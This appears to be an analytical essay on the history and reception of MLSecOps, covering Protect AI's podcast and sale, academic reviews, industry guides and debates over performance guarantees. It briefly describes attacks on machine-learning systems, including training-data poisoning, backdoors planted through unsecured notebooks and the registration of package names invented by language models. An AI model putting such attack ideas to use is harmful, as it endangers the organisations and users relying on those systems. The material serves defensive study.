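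Dehghanpisheh asked whether the "shift left" approach had a gap when applied to AI. Walton said it was "still the same concept" but the checks had to reach different people in different places, such as a researcher's Jupyter notebook. Dehghanpisheh had singled out notebooks in 2022 for much the same reason. Walton nevertheless saw them as an extension of the familiar software life cycle, with more places to protect.

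### New tools and a new director

Dehghanpisheh pressed hardest on tools. After Givental explained that a company using someone else's algorithm needs enough expertise to judge whether the algorithm is malicious, Dehghanpisheh asked whether this also meant changing the tools, since scanning a model is different from scanning source code. Givental answered "Absolutely". Dehghanpisheh then listed tools for scanning models, seeing what a company has, auditing it and tracing how its parts connect, which he supposed would complement existing processes.

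Protect AI sold products for several of these jobs, including Guardian for scanning models and Radar for visibility and auditing. The exchange is also weaker support than it first appears because Dehghanpisheh supplied the list himself. Walton began to respond but gave way to Stanley, who went back to discussing how to secure the pipeline as a whole.

Walton had offered better evidence at the start of the episode, before anyone asked about tools. He said he had applied MLSecOps to one of IBM's flagship products, but less fully than he wanted because the available tools were "still maturing". Givental later cited the MLflow flaws and said machine learning resembled the early days of DevSecOps. He doubted that Jupyter had all the safeguards that programmers could add to IntelliJ, an established code editor. Protect AI had released its free notebook scanner more than a year earlier, so low adoption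 may partly explain the gap.

Dehghanpisheh also said that companies had begun over the previous year to appoint a director of AI security, with staff and a budget. DevSecOps, by contrast, had been "hyper distributed", with nobody in a company who could call themselves the DevSecOps person. He didn't name any of these companies, and Walton had not been at FICO long enough to say how it assigned responsibility for AI security.

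Givental welcomed the new post. He said that without someone in charge, access to data became a "hot potato", where a data scientist needed certain records, security staff refused, and nobody knew who could approve the request. This is a good argument for giving one person the authority to decide, but that person could be an existing security manager. Givental also suggested that good conversations within the organisation might be enough.

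When Dehghanpisheh asked where a company should start with its processes, Givental chose making it easier for data scientists to get data safely. Walton wanted data scientists, developers and DevSecOps staff to work together and learn about one another's difficulties, which Dehghanpisheh cheerfully summarised as "spread the pain". Neither mentioned a scanner, though the question was about processes. Walton's expectation that DevSecOps staff would adapt to MLSecOps because they already had "all the prerequisite capabilities" is more telling, because he was describing new work for an existing profession.

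### How independent the podcast was

Protect AI chose the guests, and Dehghanpisheh ended the episode by directing listeners to its website for "the tools that we have that help with some of these things". The episode notes also promoted Guardian and other company projects. Some interviews came closer to advertising. Nick James, chief executive of the consultancy WhitegloveAI, recommended adding security checks throughout development, "as Protect AI espouses", and said the company had features for this. The host, Protect AI's head of product, replied by describing ModelScan, one of the company's free tools.

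The February episode deserves more weight than that. Stanley was a government official with no product to sell, and Givental and Walton had run the kind of systems they were discussing. Their advice to begin with ordinary security is especially credible because it did little to help their host's sales. But they gave no figures and described no attack on their own models, so their testimony is more useful for understanding how teams work than for judging how often machine-learning systems are attacked.

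The podcast also included criticism that touched Protect AI's own bug-bounty program. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits complained about reports of a minor flaw in which carefully chosen text makes a program's search function run almost endlessly. A friend of his had received one about code that no attacker could reach and nobody seemed to use. Dan McInerney, who reviewed submissions to the company's program, said he saw many such reports and people often appeared to copy them from automated scanners. A long list of reported flaws can therefore exaggerate the danger to users.

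### After the sale to Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. In the January 2026 interview with Palo Alto Networks, Swanson said the companies took two and a half months to integrate Protect AI's products into Prisma AIRS, the buyer's AI security platform. Adding a specialist company's tools to a general security supplier's range fits the guests' preference for extending existing practice, although how a supplier packages its products doesn't determine how customers organise their teams.

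The podcast appears to have stopped under its old name that same month. One directory lists the Season 3 finale of 21 July 2025 as the latest episode of *The MLSecOps Podcast*, and Apple shows no activity after that year. The name still appears on Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Nexus*, a web page with a 2026 copyright date that labels interviews "MLSecOps" and links to the community's events page. The page also advertises a livestream on 12 March, but this is poor evidence that the community was still holding new events, because the advertisement gives no year and uses the title of a podcast episode from July 2025. The company's *AI Nexus Galaxy*, which seems to be a later version of the page, does not mention MLSecOps.

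The MLSecOps Foundations course is still available after Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI. *Palo Alto Networks*, a page from ORISE, a US government-backed education institute, now lists the course among the company's teaching resources. After announcing that the purchase was complete, Protect AI still invited readers of its blog to join the MLSecOps community. No dated source shows whether the Slack group remains active.

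Dehghanpisheh has been less visible than Swanson since the sale. He previewed the 2025 RSA Conference on the podcast before the purchase was complete. His speaker page at 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona, gives his new position at Palo Alto Networks but lists no sessions. At the March 2026 event, his colleague Jessica Souder represented the company on a panel about overlooked weaknesses in AI, according to 4YFN's *Hacked by Design* (2026). Dehghanpisheh has made no dated public statement about MLSecOps after July 2025.

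## How outside researchers, critics and standards bodies received it

Researchers, industry groups and conference speakers outside Protect AI now use the word "MLSecOps", but this doesn't show that they took it from Dehghanpisheh or accept his argument. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* used the word more than a year before his company launched, and Neelou claims to have coined it in 2017. A publication that cites the company, repeats its wording or recommends its tools is better evidence of influence.

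### Academic reviews

Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), of the University of Bari, published what they believed was the first study of security in MLOps, *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*. They looked for an accepted definition, the known risks and the recommended remedies. They expected few academic papers on such a new subject, so they also searched for blog posts and technical articles, a method called a multivocal literature review. They found 60 promising results through Google and Google Scholar, then discarded podcasts, product release notes and anything too general to act on, which left 13.

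Only one of the 13 sources was academic, the 2022 paper that introduced "SecMLOps". The others included a definition page from MLSecOps.com (Protect AI's community site) and the articles by Saucedo and Robust Intelligence, but not Dehghanpisheh's essay. The team found no accepted definition, so they combined three to write their own, including the one from MLSecOps.com. Protect AI therefore had some influence on how academics define the term.

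The researchers extracted 15 risks and 27 recommended practices and sorted them into eight themes, such as access control, supply-chain security and security culture. Most were already familiar in cybersecurity. For example, a malicious employee is a risk to any system, and the usual remedy is to give people only the access their jobs require. The researchers considered data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model inversion specific to machine learning. They added that familiar attacks now have new targets, such as training data and models, and companies have to extend their defences to cover them. Walton made a similar point to Dehghanpisheh on the podcast, saying that the concept was the same but there were more places to protect.

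The review collects advice without testing it, and a practice could enter the list because a single article recommended it. Some of the advice doesn't fit the problem well. For example, Calefato and colleagues suggest encrypting the training data, among other measures, to prevent the manipulation of data and models. Encryption would not help the bank in the fraud example, because the attacker only has to make purchases.

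Two of Dehghanpisheh's themes also have little support in the review. Only the academic paper listed a lack of security awareness as a risk, although two other sources recommended training staff. None of the 27 practices is an inventory of AI components. The closest is recording where data came from, which the researchers took from one blog post. Dehghanpisheh gave his talk on the AI bill of materials the same year, so the idea may have been too new.

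*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) builds on this review but starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It assigns 29 attack techniques to the stages of the machine-learning pipeline and marks only eight as also belonging to traditional IT security, including phishing and the abuse of stolen accounts.

The survey's figures don't show what share of the attacks a company faces will be new, so they don't necessarily contradict Calefato's finding that most risks are familiar. The survey drew its list from a catalogue of AI attacks, so most of the entries are AI attacks. It also counts some closely related attacks separately, such as poisoning training data and eroding the integrity of a dataset, and gives the same example for both.

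The survey's list of defences is more useful. It labels 15 of the 35 as traditional IT, including ten of the 12 for setting up a system but only one of the ten for developing and evaluating models. Some of the labels are debatable, since the list treats code signing and input validation as new, though ordinary software teams have used both for years. But the general pattern fits the cases of MLflow and Ray, where a password would have stopped many attackers. Finding planted records in a training set takes different skills.

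The survey gives Protect AI's ModelScan as its example of a vulnerability scanner and a product from Wiz, another security company, as its example for the AI bill of materials. It also cites researchers who traced neural network components across 55,997 software repositories. Their work suggests that at least part of such an inventory can be automated.

The evidence for the attacks is uneven. The survey gives an example for 26 of the 29 techniques, but some of these are demonstrations by researchers rather than real incidents. At least one reference is wrong. For an attack on a service called MathGPT, the survey cites a 2021 paper that introduced a set of mathematics problems for testing models.

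Its authors call current defences "fragmented and often reactive" and identify several gaps:

- Many firms test their defences in laboratory conditions that don't resemble real attacks, and there is no standard way to compare one defence with another.
- Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install the malicious package, and the authors want automated ways to detect this.
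- Researchers have mostly tested watermarks, hidden marks that help an owner recognise a stolen model, on small image classifiers.

The lack of a standard test matters most for Dehghanpisheh's case. He argued that companies needed new tools, but a bank choosing between two model scanners has no agreed way to tell which works better, or whether either is worth the cost. Security measures can also make a system perform worse. *SecMLOps*, which develops the rival concept of that name, reports experiments on this trade-off and recommends balancing security and performance.

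### OpenSSF and the Cloud Security Alliance

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that supports free security tools, released the guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* on 5 August 2025. Two Ericsson researchers worked with two security researchers from Dell to expand it from their earlier paper on protecting AI in telecommunications. The guide describes nine stages of a machine-learning system's life, the likely attacks at each stage and the tools that might help.

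The guide recommends automating checks on data and models, keeping a version history of both, and adding a security specialist to the machine-learning team. It also advises companies to assess their existing security first, because MLSecOps is "an additional layer on top of existing cybersecurity mechanisms". Givental and Walton gave the same advice on the podcast.

OpenSSF supports two of the claims in Dehghanpisheh's essay. Citing a 2024 survey on security education, it says that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security, on average, than traditional software developers. It also finds that existing tools handle model weights and the history of training data poorly. A typical code scanner, for instance, might flag a dangerous command but overlook a program that saves its models in an unsafe format. This criticism of the tools is more convincing from OpenSSF than from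 Protect AI, because some of them are OpenSSF's own.

One of those tools, Sigstore, shows that the group would rather extend an existing method than start again. Developers already use it to sign software. A team can also use it to sign a model when training ends, so that the server can reject a file swapped in later, although a model trained on poisoned data would still pass.

The guide lists several dozen tools from other groups alongside three free ones from Protect AI: NB Defense for notebooks, ModelScan for model files and LLM Guard for language models. Neither its references nor its acknowledgments credit Protect AI with the idea of MLSecOps. The acknowledgments thank Ericsson for the paper that "served as the foundation for this work".

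The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) came out three weeks later. It explains why the subject matters but explicitly makes no recommendations. The Alliance argues that traditional security is not enough against threats such as data poisoning and that companies need an MLSecOps framework, but acknowledges that the core principles for securing infrastructure and software still apply. The overview does not mention Protect AI and mostly cites Google and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks.

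The Cloud Security Alliance planned to give practical advice in three more papers during 2025, on DevSecOps practices, threats and a reference design. The paper on threats, *MLOps Threat Model*, was still a draft in 2026, with comments open until 17 April. The Alliance had therefore endorsed the need for MLSecOps well before it worked out what companies should do.

The Cloud Security Alliance's main contribution is to widen the scope of MLOps to include running language models and AI agents, which can plan several steps and use other software. Companies often call these practices LLMOps and AgentOps, and the Alliance admits that its usage isn't standard. If the bank used an agent to answer questions about blocked payments, its security team would also have to track the agent's prompts, memory and tools. Dehghanpisheh's essay mentioned ChatGPT, but its detailed examples were about notebooks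 and the libraries used to build models.

### A poll of security professionals

Few security professionals seem to have adopted MLSecOps by late 2024. Natalia Semenova, an AI security architect at Nvidia, ran a live poll while introducing the practice at ISC2's 2024 Security Congress in Las Vegas. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, reported that about 14% of respondents said their business already had MLSecOps and almost half said they had no current plans to introduce it.

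The poll is a rough sign that MLSecOps was new to many people in the profession, but the 14% can't be used as an adoption rate. ISC2 did not publish the exact question or the number of people who answered, and "having" MLSecOps could mean anything from a dedicated team to a few checks on models. The respondents were also people who had chosen a session on the subject, not a sample of companies. They may have been unusually interested in it, but experienced teams may have stayed away because the session was for beginners.

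Semenova's talk supported the view that MLSecOps extends existing work. The stages she described matched those of DevSecOps, and the components, such as access control, digital signatures and limits on requests, were familiar. She said that people who could secure containers, the packages in which companies often run software, already knew some of what they needed to secure a Jupyter notebook.

She also gave an example that ordinary controls do not handle easily. Suppose a company gives a chatbot everyone's pay records so it can tell employees what they will earn next month. An employee could ask what the chief information officer will earn, and the chatbot might answer. A conventional database can restrict each employee to certain rows, but that method does not work on a model trained on all the records. The company could avoid part of the problem by keeping pay out of the training data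 and letting the chatbot look up only the records that the person asking may see.

The ISC2 article also shows one of the clearest signs of Protect AI's influence. It defines MLSecOps as "the integration of security practices and considerations into the" development and deployment of machine learning, without naming a source. According to Calefato and colleagues, MLSecOps.com used the same words, and Swanson also used them in his 2023 interview. The wording is distinctive enough that it probably came from Protect AI, directly or through someone else.

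### Cattell's simpler approach

Sven Cattell, the president of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, thought that discussions of machine-learning security moved too quickly to exotic attacks. In AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, he argued that a very simple model of risk management works for machine learning and is a better starting point. The title comes from a joke about a physicist who simplifies a problem by assuming that a cow is a sphere. Cattell criticized NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act for ignoring this simple model, and did not mention Protect AI.

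Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so a supplier can dismiss any particular failure as part of the normal error rate. Cattell wanted contracts to prevent this by stating how well the model must work, how to measure that, and how quickly the supplier must fix it if it falls short. He took the idea from anti-virus software. Its makers guarantee limits on missed malware and false alarms, outside organisations test the products, and the makers promise to respond to critical problems within a set time.

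A bank buying a fraud model might require it to catch 95% of fraudulent payments, check this each month against payments customers dispute, and give the supplier two days to fix a shortfall. One advantage is that the bank would not need to know whether an attacker had poisoned the data or customers had changed how they spend.

Cattell acknowledged that the approach has practical problems. Nobody can measure a spam filter's exact error rate over the past day, and user reports arrive late and vary with the user's mood. A good average can also hide a serious weakness. A product that catches 99.995% of all malware may be useless to a customer if it catches only 99% of ransomware, so the guarantee needs separate figures for important groups. Some flaws also can't be repaired quickly. Cattell described how the coding model Codex suggested C code with obvious memory flaws because it had learned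 from old programs full of them. Its maintainers saw no workable way to clean the data and ignored the researchers who contacted them for months.

Cattell's approach also leaves out some of the threats that concerned Dehghanpisheh. Cattell said that it did not address privacy or model theft. It would also have missed the MLflow flaws, since an attacker could steal a company's credentials without making its models less accurate. A back door that an attacker has not yet used would not lower measured performance either. A performance guarantee is therefore a good addition to ordinary security, but not a replacement for it.

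Cattell also complained that much research focuses on attacks that seldom happen. He found adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, interesting in theory, but thought defenders should concentrate on what attackers actually do. People trying to get malware past a detection model mostly used simple tricks, such as adding useless but harmless-looking components to the program or packing it to make its contents harder to read. Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, largely agreed, making a similar complaint about research that assumes complete access to a model.

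### Dehghanpisheh's reply

Dehghanpisheh (2023) responded to Cattell's essay in *Spherical Steaks in ML*, published on Protect AI's blog on 10 May. He called the essay "great" but interpreted its central image, the spherical cow, in nearly the opposite way. He used it to mean a dangerous oversimplification, such as assuming that a model is invulnerable to certain attacks. He advised machine-learning teams to consider a wider range of attacks, while Cattell wanted them to start with a basic guarantee and worry less about unusual attacks.

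Dehghanpisheh addressed Cattell's proposal in one passage, pointing out that a supplier might base its guarantee on average use, while a customer needs the model for one particular purpose. An attacker could then look for weaknesses in that use, which he said would make minimum guarantees required by regulators "useless". The risk is real, but Cattell had already discussed it and recommended separate figures for different groups. Those figures would not reveal every weakness, but they would make the guarantee considerably more useful than one based on average use.

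Dehghanpisheh then warned that an attacker who got into an unsecured Jupyter notebook could plant a back door in a model, and he ended by recommending NB Defense. The advice may be sound, but it largely failed to answer Cattell's main question of whether a measurable promise and a deadline for repairs would better protect customers.

He could have made a stronger case by connecting the two ideas. A supplier that has promised to repair a model within two days needs to know which data, code and libraries went into it, and the inventory that Dehghanpisheh later promoted would help with that. Cattell's guarantee would also help a company notice a problem before it knew the cause.

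### Objections to the name

Some of the criticism concerned the term "MLSecOps". In security, "SecOps" usually means the daily work of watching for attacks and responding to them. The hosts of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) asked whether "MLSecOps" was just "DevSecOps" with "Dev" replaced by "ML", adding, "This has nothing to do with SecOps, right?" Their guest was Diana Kelley of Protect AI, according to the episode listing for *Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025).

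The confusion extended beyond the hosts. ISC2 quoted Semenova as saying that MLSecOps "integrates SecOps with ML operations", which suggests a close connection, and its article also had to explain that the term did not mean using machine learning to do SecOps. A name that needs this much explanation is poorly suited to bringing data scientists and security staff together.

On The Secure Developer, Podjarny told Swanson that he had a "love/hate relationship" with the older term "DevSecOps", without explaining why. He did not object to "MLSecOps", and he called Protect AI's community site a great source of information. He also asked why the company had chosen "ML" over "AI". Swanson said the choice was partly "messaging", because the company wanted to appeal to machine-learning engineers, who run these systems and who, in its view, are responsible for protecting them.

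The technology writer Igboanugo David Ugochukwu wrote in *DevSecOps for MLOps* (2026) that the term "sounds like consultant-speak" and that he had been sceptical. He changed his mind after auditing machine-learning pipelines at eleven companies over eighteen months, and decided that people needed the term because they needed the concept.

His most useful example involved no attacker. An online retailer began checking each new batch of training data automatically, and twelve jobs failed in the first week, which annoyed the data scientists. In the second week, the checks caught a supplier's system sending missing values that the pipeline recorded as zeros. The model would have treated zero as the value for a premium customer. The same kind of check might catch a crude poisoning attempt, so the company gained some security from what was mainly quality control.

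Ugochukwu does not name the companies, and he advised several of them, so he has a stake in the demand for such work. His opening story is also inconsistent. He introduces an engineer at a healthcare start-up that builds a diagnostic model, but the engineer then reports a fault in a fraud model that handles 40,000 transactions a day. According to Ugochukwu, an attacker had altered a script that prepared the training data, and the company kept no record of when the data changed. If the story is accurate, such a record would have helped the team trace the damage. But the attacker changed a script, and ordinary DevSecOps already has ways to review and sign code.
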